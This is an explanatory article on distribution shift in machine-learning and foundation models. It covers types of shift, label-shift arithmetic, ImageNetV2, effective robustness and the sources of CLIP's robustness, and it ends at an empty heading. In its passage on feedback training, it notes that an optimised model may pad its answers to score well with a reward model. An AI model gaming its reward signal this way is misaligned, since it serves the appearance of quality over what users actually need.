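# Distribution shift in foundation models: scale, continual training and multiple modalities

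## What distribution shift means for a pretrained model

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model is later applied to. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the function gives good answers on a large set of examples. Whether it will give good answers on new examples depends on where those examples come from. Standard theory assumes that they come from the same source as the training examples, in the same proportions. In practice, this assumption often fails, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, a law changes, or users start writing in new slang.

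A foundation model is trained on very large, broad data and then used or adapted for many tasks. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots. Breadth makes some shifts milder, because the training data already cover more kinds of input. It also makes shift harder to identify, since often nobody outside the developer knows what the data contain.

Let x be an input, such as a photograph or a question, let y be the correct output, and let p(x, y) be the probability of that pair. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines distribution shift as p_train(x, y) ≠ p_test(x, y), where the test distribution can be the one found in real use. An input that is likely under a training distribution is in-distribution, and an unlikely one is out-of-distribution (OOD). Both terms depend on which training distribution is meant, so a chest X-ray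 is OOD for a model trained on holiday photos but in-distribution for one trained on a radiology department's images.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes the consequence as a sum:

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

Here R_P(f) is the average error of the model f on its training distribution P, R_Q(f) is its average error on the distribution Q that it meets in use, and Δ(f) is the change in error from P to Q. More examples from P help reduce R_P(f), but they don't limit Δ(f), which can't be bounded without some assumption about how P and Q relate. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the meanings of the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. A model that receives only pictures cannot detect the change. Researchers therefore classify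 shifts by what they assume stays fixed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be tested on cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but little in the training data resembles it.

Models often fail under distribution shift because they rely on spurious correlations, where a feature predicts the answer in the training data but not in use. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate covariate shift with training photos of a dog in front of grass and a test photo of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. A classifier that had learned to look for grass would have no useful cue in the test photo. Zhao uses a toy example to explain why more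 of the same data would not help. Each input has a core feature that always gives the right answer and a shortcut that matches the answer more often in some environments than in others. If the shortcut matches equally often, and at a high rate, in every training environment, nothing in the data shows that it is unreliable, and the model may learn to rely on it because it is easier to learn.

In label shift, the proportions of the answers, p(y), change, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x | y), stays the same. In flu season, for example, more patients have flu, but flu still causes the same cough and fever.

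Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). Americans use different words for a soft drink depending on where they live, so a translation that is right in one region is wrong in another, even though the input is the same. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the meanings of job titles also change over the years. Usage of the term varies, and Tamang and colleagues apply it mainly to the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats.

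University of Pennsylvania lecture notes titled *distribution shift* treat change over time, between environments and between groups of people as mostly separate from the three types in this classification. The passing of a year can produce any of the three, or all of them together.

### A worked case of label shift

Label shift can change what a model's output means even when its error rates stay the same. For example, suppose a medical test comes back positive for 90% of sick people (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of healthy people (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 people are sick (10% prevalence), 90 of them test positive, but so do 90 of the 900 healthy people, so only half of the positive results are correct.

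If prevalence rises to 30%, the test finds 270 of the 300 sick people and wrongly flags 70 of the 700 healthy ones. A positive result is then right 270 times in 340, or about 79% of the time, while a negative result is right about 95% of the time, down from about 99%. Overall accuracy is 90% in both populations, so anyone who monitors only that figure will miss the change. A doctor who had learned that a positive result is right only half the time would now dismiss too many sick patients.

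The arithmetic works because the two error rates are the same in both populations. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove this for any fixed classifier under label shift. The classifier's prediction depends only on the input, and label shift leaves the distribution of inputs for each label unchanged, so the probability of each prediction given each true label stays the same too.

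The same fact lets them estimate prevalence from the share of positive tests. In the example, that share is 0.1 + 0.8π at prevalence π, so if a clinic sees 34% positives, prevalence must be 30%. This requires no newly confirmed diagnoses. Their method, Black Box Shift Estimation, does this for many classes at once by inverting the classifier's table of right and wrong predictions, and it fails when the classifier cannot tell some classes apart. The motivating case is a pneumonia detector built in August, when 0.1% of patients in the training set have the disease. In January, it flags 5% of patients.

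All of this assumes that the shift was a label shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures, demographic change and evolving clinical practice as reasons prevalence changes. But a change in clinical practice may well alter the scans and notes themselves, and then the error rates no longer carry over.

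### How a foundation model is trained

The pneumonia detector has one training set, labeled by physicians. A foundation model usually goes through several training stages, and what counts as a right answer differs between them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across a huge body of text. Training lowers the average cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

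Many models that connect images with text pretrain with a contrastive objective, as OpenAI's CLIP did in 2021. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Given a batch of N images with their captions, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. For image i the loss is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

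where s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ sets how sharply differences count. A matching loss goes from captions to images. This is cross-entropy again, with the captions in the batch in place of the vocabulary. The objective needs no fixed list of categories, so a user can later sort photographs by writing "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picking the closer caption. That is zero-shot use, applying a model to a task with no training examples of that task.

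Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task or behaviour, for example on instructions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from feedback then adjusts the model towards outputs that score well. Yang and colleagues break the version with human feedback into three steps: developers fine-tune the model on good answers, train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and train the language model to produce answers that score well on the reward model.

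Distribution shift occurs within this last procedure. Zhao points out that people compared answers from one distribution, while the optimised model produces answers from another, so the reward model scores kinds of answer that nobody rated. If the raters tended to prefer detailed answers, the finished model may pad its answers.

Real pipelines can be even longer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes pretraining, midtraining and a long-context extension for the base model, followed by fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning for the version that reasons before it answers. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) define midtraining as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general pretraining data. To measure how much the distance between stages matters, they pretrained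 models of up to 1 billion parameters on web text, varied the midtraining mix, and fine-tuned each model on several datasets.

For the largest model, a mix with 20% code cut the loss on Python code after fine-tuning from 2.17 to 1.89. A mix with 12% mathematics cut the loss on school maths problems from 0.94 to 0.85 but did not reduce the loss on Python. Gains were larger when the added data's token frequencies were closer than web text's to those of the fine-tuning data; in the smallest models the correlation was 0.87. These models are tiny by current standards, and token counts are a crude measure of similarity. Still, developers create distribution shift between training stages on purpose, and its size affects what the model learns.

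### Why one known training distribution is too coarse

A single P and a single Q cannot describe shift across so many stages. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs separately for each stage. Let D_k be the data distribution of stage k. An input x is OOD with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under D_k in some specified sense, such as having a probability below a threshold τ_k or lying outside an estimate of the region that the stage's data cover. The input is OOD for the foundation model if it is OOD with respect to at least one stage that matters for the task.

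Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. It may resemble the pretraining data, which includes a lot of code, but be unlike the instructions used in fine-tuning. If the model then answers badly, it has failed to follow the instruction, rather than lacked the programming knowledge. Adding a few fine-tuning examples in the new format would be a more natural fix than adding more code to pretraining.

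Whoever applies the definition must choose the threshold and the relevant stages, so two careful people can classify the same input differently. The definition also considers only inputs, so an ordinary question whose correct answer has changed since training counts as in-distribution. Because the definition can miss concept shift in this way, the older three-way classification is still necessary.

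A more practical difficulty is that D_k may be unknown. Wang and colleagues call a distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or a skewed subset are available, and unobservable if there is no sample. Pretraining data often belong to the last two groups, especially for proprietary models. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes the size, make-up and origin of these corpora as hard to audit, and warns that test questions can end up in them. A model may then score well on a supposedly unfamiliar benchmark partly because it has memorized some of the test material. It is also hard to check from the outside whether a text was in the training data, because language is so repetitive that a text the model never saw can look as predictable as one it did.

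One way around the problem is to train a small model on known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain practically no spelling mistakes. It then adds typos to a chosen percentage of the words, so the inputs are unfamiliar by design and the percentage controls how unfamiliar they are. The drawback is that the model is very different from any that people use.

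Outside researchers can check for overlap directly only if the training corpus is open. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models (which process both images and text), reports with 95% confidence that for at least 90% of open models, the overlap between the training corpora and a set of its unusual images is 5% or less.

### Scale, continual training and several modalities

Scaling means training larger models on more data, in the hope that a broad enough training set will leave little outside it. Wang and colleagues accept that scaling keeps improving behaviour on many kinds of unfamiliar input. But no corpus can hold more than a tiny fraction of the nearly 10^40 ordered pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so a model has to learn the procedure for multiplying them or guess. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which neural networks failed at exact multi-digit arithmetic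 beyond modest sizes, although a model that can call a calculator no longer has to do the calculation itself. To test whether a larger model is more robust or just better at everything, researchers measure effective robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on the original test predicts.

Making a model larger does not update the facts it learned in training. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023 that is asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. It may assign more probability to Paris Saint-Germain than to Inter Miami, the club he joined that year. The question is familiar, and only its answer has changed. Retraining from scratch for every such change is expensive, so developers also resume training on newer data, which are themselves a shift from the old data. The literature uses "continual learning" and "lifelong learning" interchangeably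 to mean training one model on data that keep arriving while trying to preserve what it has already learned.

When a model takes both images and text, its input can differ from the training data in more ways. The picture or the wording can be unusual, or a familiar picture and familiar wording can appear in a combination absent from training. In one set of tests that Yang and colleagues survey, researchers added noise, blur or filtering to the pictures given to such models. Gaussian noise, a random speckle across the whole image, lowered performance the most, and questions with several connectives such as "and" and "or" also caused problems. When the model controls a robot, its outputs are movements, and a wrong movement changes the next image it receives.

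## How robustness was measured, from ImageNet to CLIP

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs from the web. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers by training them on about 1.28 million of its photos, in 1,000 categories, and counting how often they chose the right category for a fixed set of other ImageNet photos. By 2019, researchers had been reusing those test photos for almost ten years, often choosing designs and settings by how well they scored on them. The published accuracies might therefore have depended partly on quirks of those images.

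### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second test set of 10,000 photos, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced the original. They also searched Flickr, considered only photos uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels under the original instructions.

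Every model scored lower on it, typically by about 12 points. AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and PNASNet, the most accurate model on the original test, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues equate the loss with about five years of progress in the field. They split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L_S and L_S′ are a model's error rates on the old and new test photos, and L_D and L_D′ are its error rates on the distributions they were drawn from. The adaptivity gap, L_S − L_D, results from tuning models to the old photos. The distribution gap is L_D − L_D′, and the remaining term, L_D′ − L_S′, is due to chance in sampling the new photos.

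Luck can't explain a drop of this size. With 10,000 photos, even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most 2 points either way. Tuning to the old photos would have left a different pattern, because newer models had gone through more rounds of it and so should have gained less on the new test. In fact, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their accuracies lay close to a straight line (in percent):

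acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test was therefore worth about 1.1 points on the new one.

That leaves the distribution gap as the main cause. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate photos, so small choices in cleaning the data seem to have made ImageNetV2 harder. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) introduces VisDiff, an automatic method for describing the differences between two image sets in words, and reports that ImageNetV2 has more people in its photos and more images of the kind found on social media.

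### Separating robustness from accuracy

Accuracy on the new test followed accuracy on the old one so closely that a technique could seem to make a model more robust just by making it more accurate. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point better on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for A.

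Their solution is to compare each model with ordinary models of the same original accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_original(f))

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model that scores x on the original test. A model with ρ = 0 does exactly as well as its original accuracy predicts.

To estimate β, Taori and colleagues use only standard models, meaning those trained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet data with no special technique for robustness. They convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a straight line to the results:

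logit β(x) = a · logit(x) + b

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while raising it from 90% to 95%, which removes half of the remaining errors, adds 0.75. A straight line fitted to logits also never predicts an accuracy below 0% or above 100% when converted back to percentages, as a line fitted to raw percentages can.

Fitting the line to only the AlexNet and PNASNet scores above gives rough values of a ≈ 0.91 and b ≈ −0.48. A model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet has a logit of 1.16, so the line predicts a logit of 0.58 on ImageNetV2, or 64.1% accuracy. If the model scored 66%, its effective robustness would be about 1.9 points.

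A technique can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse, by lowering both its standard and its shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is how much the technique changes a model's shifted accuracy. The two measures differ for adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny alterations chosen to make it misclassify them. On one test of near-identical video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among the ResNet-50 models, a common type of network, average relative robustness was −8.5 points. Adversarially trained models did better on the frames than their low standard accuracy predicted, but worse than ordinary models.

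### What helped on natural shifts

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 models under 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used a technique intended to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. Most of the conditions were synthetic shifts, in which researchers alter existing images, for example by adding noise, blur or simulated fog. Natural shifts use unmodified images from a different source.

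Besides ImageNetV2 and sets of video frames, the natural shifts included several tests that researchers still use:

- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-R (for "renditions") contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A contains photos from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

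An ideal classifier should lose little accuracy on ImageNetV2, since people do about equally well on it and on the original test. For the standard models, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well (r² = 0.95).

Techniques that worked against synthetic shifts did little against natural ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. One model, trained on images with altered color saturation, lost only 1 point when the saturation changed, while an ordinary model lost 12. On video frames, it lost 18 points, nearly as many as the ordinary model's 19.

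More varied training data was the only intervention that improved robustness on several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection had −0.23. Shrinking the usual training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness. These results suggest that the source of the extra images matters more than their number.

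The gains on ImageNet-R were much larger, up to 29.1 points with extra data. Taori and colleagues warn that the Instagram images may have included many drawings and paintings, which would make ImageNet-R more familiar to models trained on those images than to models trained only on ImageNet.

### Accuracy on the line

Most of the earlier evidence for straight lines came from ImageNet and from rebuilt versions of other tests. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for them more widely in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of datasets, they plotted every model's accuracy on the distribution it was trained for against its accuracy on a shifted one. They used the probit scale, which stretches the ends much as the logit does.

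The fits were tight. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the fit across 1,060 models tested on a rebuilt version had an R² of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect line. A satellite-image task had an R² of 0.984 across 162 models, even though the training images dated from 2002 to 2013, the test images dated from 2016 to 2018, and the shifted score was for the worst-performing region of the world. Older methods such as nearest neighbors, which labels an image by finding similar training images, fell on the same lines as neural networks. Training for longer, or on anything from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, only moved a model along the line.

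Theory had not predicted this. The standard bounds limit how far apart the two accuracies can be, so they can be used to predict one from the other only when the two are almost equal. In these experiments the two were often far apart, yet one could still be predicted from the other.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of why. Suppose there are two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs for each form a round Gaussian cloud with center yμ and spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift move the center to y(αμ + cΔ), where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and change the spread to γσ. Applying the probit Φ⁻¹ to the new accuracy gives

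Φ⁻¹(acc_shift) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_original) + c θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero. Every classifier chosen without knowledge of Δ therefore falls near the same line, with slope α/γ. Pretraining data from other sources could contain information about Δ, and a model that learned from it could fall above the line.

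Pretrained models gave mixed results. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images were more accurate than models trained from scratch, but stayed on the same line. On photos from wildlife cameras in new locations, the pretrained models followed a different line from those trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety of viewpoints may have helped, but did not test this.

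Under some shifts, accuracy on the original data had no clear linear relationship with accuracy on the new data. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumor tissue in slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new one. A hospital could therefore learn almost nothing from the original accuracy about how well these models would work on its own slides. The correlation was also weaker with a different split of the wildlife data.

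When Miller and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that its pixel values varied together as they do in real pictures. This fits the simplified model, which produces a line when the shift scales the spread of the data equally in every direction.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) predicts models' accuracy under shift from a similar linear pattern in how often they agree with each other. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features, can reverse the correlation, so that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution have lower accuracy on the shifted one. The linear trend therefore needs to be checked for each shift, and effective robustness means little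 when ordinary models don't follow a predictable trend.

### CLIP's results without ImageNet training

Almost all the models that Taori and colleagues tested were trained on ImageNet, so it was hard to tell whether their weakness under shift came from deep learning in general or from ImageNet in particular. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, offered a way to separate the two because it was trained instead on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. OpenAI's announcement of the model describes these data as unfiltered, highly varied and very noisy.

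To use CLIP zero-shot on ImageNet, a user writes one caption for each of the 1,000 class names, and CLIP predicts the class whose caption embedding is closest to the photo's embedding. The caption embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier, which needs none of ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled training photos.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, compares the best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet. Figures are percentages, and differences are in percentage points.

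| Test | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

Because the two models have equal ImageNet accuracy, the ResNet's score on each shifted test estimates β(76.2%), and the last column estimates CLIP's effective robustness. The ImageNetV2 estimate can be checked against the results of Taori and colleagues, who list a ResNet-101 with 76.2% on ImageNet that lies only 0.08 points above their fitted line. Subtracting 0.08 from the ResNet's 64.3% gives β(76.2%) ≈ 64.2%. CLIP's effective robustness is therefore 70.1 − 64.2, or about 5.9 points, well above the 2.1 points of the ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes. CLIP still loses 6.1 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2,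 about half as many as the ResNet.

The same reasoning gives about 35, 40 and 51 points on ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, if the ResNet-101 lies close to the line there too. These estimates are rougher. ObjectNet and ImageNet-R cover only 113 and 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Taori and colleagues fit β to accuracy on those classes alone. Two models with the same accuracy on all 1,000 classes may differ on these subsets. Having fewer classes also helps explain why CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet.

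The 74-point difference on ImageNet-A is the largest but the least informative. The test consists of photos that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and a ResNet-50 has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as this ResNet-101. Ordinary models below that accuracy score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above it each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The ResNet-101's score of 2.7% therefore partly reflects how researchers selected the photos.

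CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy under seven natural shifts. Some of the remaining gap came from mismatched labels. To recognize a "person" in one set of video frames, an ImageNet classifier has to combine its scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, because ImageNet has no general class for people. CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Switching to each dataset's own class names raised CLIP's accuracy on those frames by 26.9 points and its average effective robustness across the seven shifts by about 5 points.

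OpenAI compared models trained for a benchmark to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past questions. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's features on ImageNet's training photos raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but did not improve its average accuracy under shift. But CLIP's training data were also far more varied than ImageNet, so a sketch may be out-of-distribution for ImageNet but in-distribution for CLIP. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that removing training images similar to the test images lowers CLIP's scores on sketches and renditions.

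Despite its high effective robustness on the ImageNet variants, CLIP did much worse on some other kinds of image. It read 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI attributed this to poor generalization to images that CLIP's training data did not cover. A smaller CLIP model scored 13% on the satellite task and 7% on the wildlife task that Miller and colleagues had used.

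### The 2021 Stanford forecast

In August 2021, Stanford researchers published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the report that gave foundation models their name. It predicted that pretraining would make models substantially more robust but would be "not a panacea for distribution shifts".

The report names spurious correlations as one of the limits. A broad dataset may supply enough counterexamples for a model to learn not to rely on a misleading cue that holds in only part of the training data, and there was already some evidence of this in pretrained text models. But the model is likely to learn a cue that holds throughout both the pretraining data and the adaptation data. The report therefore predicted that foundation models would reduce the problem in some tasks and worsen it in others, depending on how each task relates to the training data.

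*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from later experiments. Pretraining can help a model extrapolate to inputs outside its task's training data, but it does not remove the biases in those data. For example, a pretrained dog classifier might do better on drawings of dogs but still rely just as much on the grass behind them.

The Stanford report also warned of limits to extrapolation and of drift over time. It predicted that people would use foundation models further and further outside their training distribution, because the models need few or no examples of a new task. Drift still affects language models in 2026. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that performance worsens steadily as the time between training and test text grows, and that it worsens more when models are trained on older text and tested on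 newer text than the other way around.

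## Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP differed from earlier image classifiers in its data, its training objective and its use of language, so its high scores under shift did not show which difference was responsible. OpenAI had already found that the design and size of the network did not affect effective robustness, which is the accuracy under shift beyond what a model's accuracy on the original distribution predicts.

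Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five remaining explanations: the size of the training set, its distribution, language supervision during training, prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. If language made CLIP robust, writing captions for existing images would help, but if the images did, developers would need to collect different ones.

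### Testing five explanations

Taori et al. and Miller et al. had already found that training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, so Fang et al. ran no new experiment on dataset size.

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photos come from Flickr, where uploaders had written titles, descriptions and tags. The researchers recovered this text for 463,622 training photos, and it included the photo's class in 94% of cases. They then trained one network on the photos and captions with CLIP's objective, and another on the same photos with ordinary class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line under shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

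The caption-trained models were weak, reaching at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet with only the original text. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on this set have extra robustness, which places them above the ImageNet line. The researchers first trained a network on the images alone, using SimCLR, a method that learns to match two altered copies of the same image. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, which they found by a simple word search.

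This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and its effective robustness was similar. The first model's labels still came from the captions, but its training involved no language model.

The YFCC experiment couldn't rule out the contrastive loss as the cause of CLIP's robustness, because SimCLR is also a contrastive method. To test the loss, Fang and colleagues evaluated networks pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR's successor and related methods, and found that these networks had little or no effective robustness.

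Prompts were the last possible cause. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred experiments with one trained CLIP model, varying the class names, the number of synonyms and the wording around them, and sometimes adding random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only because they made the model less accurate. Random guessing has the same effect. Suppose an ordinary model scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 64.1% on ImageNetV2, as predicted by the line fitted earlier to AlexNet and PNASNet. If it guesses at random on a quarter of the photos, its scores fall to about 57.2% and 48.1%. The line predicts 44.6% on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 57.2% on ImageNet, so the guessing model appears to have gained 3.5 points of effective robustness.

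Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its training distribution. Language helped indirectly, because web images often come with captions, which makes it easy to collect varied data without paying people to label it. But they reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, and "the training distribution" includes every property of the images. Later work tried to find out which of those properties matter.

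### Mixing data sources

If variety alone made models robust, combining several sources of images should make them more robust. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained separate CLIP models on six sources, with 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections from general web pages, Conceptual Captions and LAION.

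No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, the closest copy of the original test, all six sources produced the same line.

When half of the 15 million pairs came from Flickr and half from LAION, the models' line lay between the lines for the two sources, so mixing them did not combine their strengths. Using all 30 million available pairs gave the same intermediate line. As the share of LAION rose, the line moved smoothly from the Flickr line to the LAION line.

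Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a model much like the Gaussian one from *Accuracy on the Line*. There are two classes, whose centers lie at μ₁ and −μ₁ in the original test and at μ₂ and −μ₂ in the shifted one. Training on a given source produces a linear classifier that points, on average, in a direction θ. On the probit scale, accuracy on the shifted test is then proportional to accuracy on the original test, with slope

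slope(θ) = s₂ cos(μ₂, θ) / (s₁ cos(μ₁, θ))

where s₁ and s₂ measure how clearly the two classes separate in each test. The number of training examples raises or lowers both accuracies but cancels out of the slope.

Mixing sources A and B gives a direction wθ_A + (1 − w)θ_B, where w is the share of A. Apart from constants, the slope is the ratio of μ₂·θ to μ₁·θ, so mixing adds the sources' weighted numerators and their weighted denominators. If b and d are positive, (a + c)/(b + d) lies between a/b and c/d. The denominators here are positive when each source gives better than chance accuracy on the original test. In that case, the mixture's slope lies between the slopes of its sources.

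Nguyen and colleagues use the same theory to prove that filtering the raw data with an existing model improves the slope if that model is more robust than one trained on the raw data. LAION's creators had done something similar by discarding every pair whose image and text CLIP rated as too dissimilar. It is uncertain whether the theorem applies to their filtering, since nobody had measured the robustness of a model trained on the unfiltered data.

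The experiments all used a ResNet-50 and datasets that were small compared with OpenAI's 400 million pairs. They still narrow down what Fang and colleagues could have meant by a more diverse distribution. Adding a source made a model less robust on a given shift if the new images were less useful for that shift than the old ones.

### Rare concepts

If training images help with the kinds of test image they resemble, how often a concept appears in the training data should also matter. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish", "abbey" and "brushing teeth", from 27 test sets. For each concept, they counted the image-caption pairs in five pretraining datasets that contained it in both the caption and the image. They used a text search to find concepts in the captions and an image-tagging model to find them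 in the images.

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a concept rose with the logarithm of its frequency f:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f

If b is 10 points, going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept would raise accuracy by 10 points, but the next 10 points would take 9,000 more examples and the 10 after that 90,000 more. The pattern held for different networks and for datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs. It also held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a 200-million-image dataset, although accuracy fell substantially.

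These results compare different concepts, and rare ones may also be harder to recognize. For example, a model has to tell a wormsnake apart from many other snakes. Part of the slope may therefore reflect difficulty, and the formula may overstate how much extra examples of one concept would help.

More than two thirds of the concepts, however, made up an almost negligible share of the pretraining data. Concept frequencies were also strongly correlated across datasets (0.63 to 0.97), so a developer who switches from one web collection to another will mostly find the same gaps. Enlarging a collection is an inefficient way to fill them. If a concept appears in one pair per million, a dataset of 400 million pairs has 400 examples, and getting 4,000 from the same kind of source would take 4 billion pairs. Searching for images of that concept would take much less effort.

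To test the effect directly, Udandarao and colleagues built a set of 130,000 images of 290 rare concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap narrowed among the larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

### Similar images and familiar styles

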